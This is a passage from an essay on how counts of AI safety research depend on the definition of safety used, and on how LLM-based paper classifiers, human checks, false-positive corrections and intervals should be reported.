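How central a researcher's work is to AI safety can depend on the definition a count uses. Riedel and Deibel's rule about motivation is hard to apply, even for them. In a discussion of their database, one of them called the Dan Hendrycks papers it included "very borderline" and thought they should probably be left out. But Silva says that Roytburg and Miller's definition follows a safety agenda that Hendrycks co-wrote.

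ETO wanted a definition of safety that would cover many reasonable views. It reasons that a system in use may encounter conditions that were absent from its training, including inputs designed to make it fail. On that view, an attack on an image classifier is as much a safety problem as a jailbreak. ETO acknowledges that people with a more specific concern may have a different body of research in mind from the one it counts.

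The broad definition is the better starting point for measuring a shift from image classifiers to language models, because it includes the early work. A middle option is to define safety by the most capable systems of each period. The image classifiers of 2016 would qualify under that rule, but an attack on a similar classifier in 2025 might not. This would be fairer to the early years, but it would also make robustness fall faster, since work on older systems would stop counting as they aged. A count that used this definition would have to report others alongside it.

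The narrow definition is better for measuring how much research addresses the newest systems. A count that labels papers by topic in both the safety and reliability classes could report the two results side by side.

### What a good count should publish

A good count should apply one written set of categories, with examples of borderline cases, to every year, and use the same labeller throughout. People should write the categories. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared six ways of having an LLM describe the main groups of papers in a literature, using 100 published reviews as a test. The LLMs were unreliable when they had to work out the groups themselves, and did better when an algorithm had already grouped the papers by their citations. The study tested describing groups rather than labelling single papers, but it suggests that an LLM shouldn't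 invent the topics it will count.

It should also include a human check for each year, covering papers that the classifier rejected as well as those it accepted. This check would be more useful if it included extra papers from the classes next to safety, where the missed ones are likely to be, and then weighted the results to match the whole corpus. A simple random sample would contain too few safety papers. They were so rare in 2020 that 500 papers chosen at random from Silva's corpus for that year would probably include only two or three. At least two people should read each paper without seeing the model's label, and their rate of agreement should be published with the count. The workload is manageable, since ETO's staff read enough abstracts to cover 400 a year for seven years.

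These samples would let anyone correct the totals. If *q* is the fraction of papers that the classifier labels as safety, the true fraction is

*s* = (*q* − *F*) ÷ (*R* − *F*)

When safety papers are rare, a difference of less than one percentage point in a classifier's false-positive rate can change the corrected estimate of their share tenfold. Suppose that a classifier with 80% recall labels 1.5% of papers as safety. The true share is about 1.3% if the false-positive rate is 0.5%, but about 0.1% if the rate is 1.4%. An error rate calculated across all years can't show which of these rates applied in 2020.

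Researchers should publish each paper's labels, including secondary topics, and include the papers that fell just outside the safety class. Readers could then merge jailbreaks with robustness, separate RLHF from other alignment training, or add back papers on image classifiers. A trend that holds under most of these groupings is much more convincing than one that appears only under the original grouping.

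Each share needs an interval and an explanation of what the interval covers. An interval for sampling error doesn't cover the choice of definition, which can be the largest source of uncertainty. In the invented example, 10 robustness papers out of 26 gives an interval of about 22% to 57%, but the share under the broad definition was 91%, which is outside that interval.
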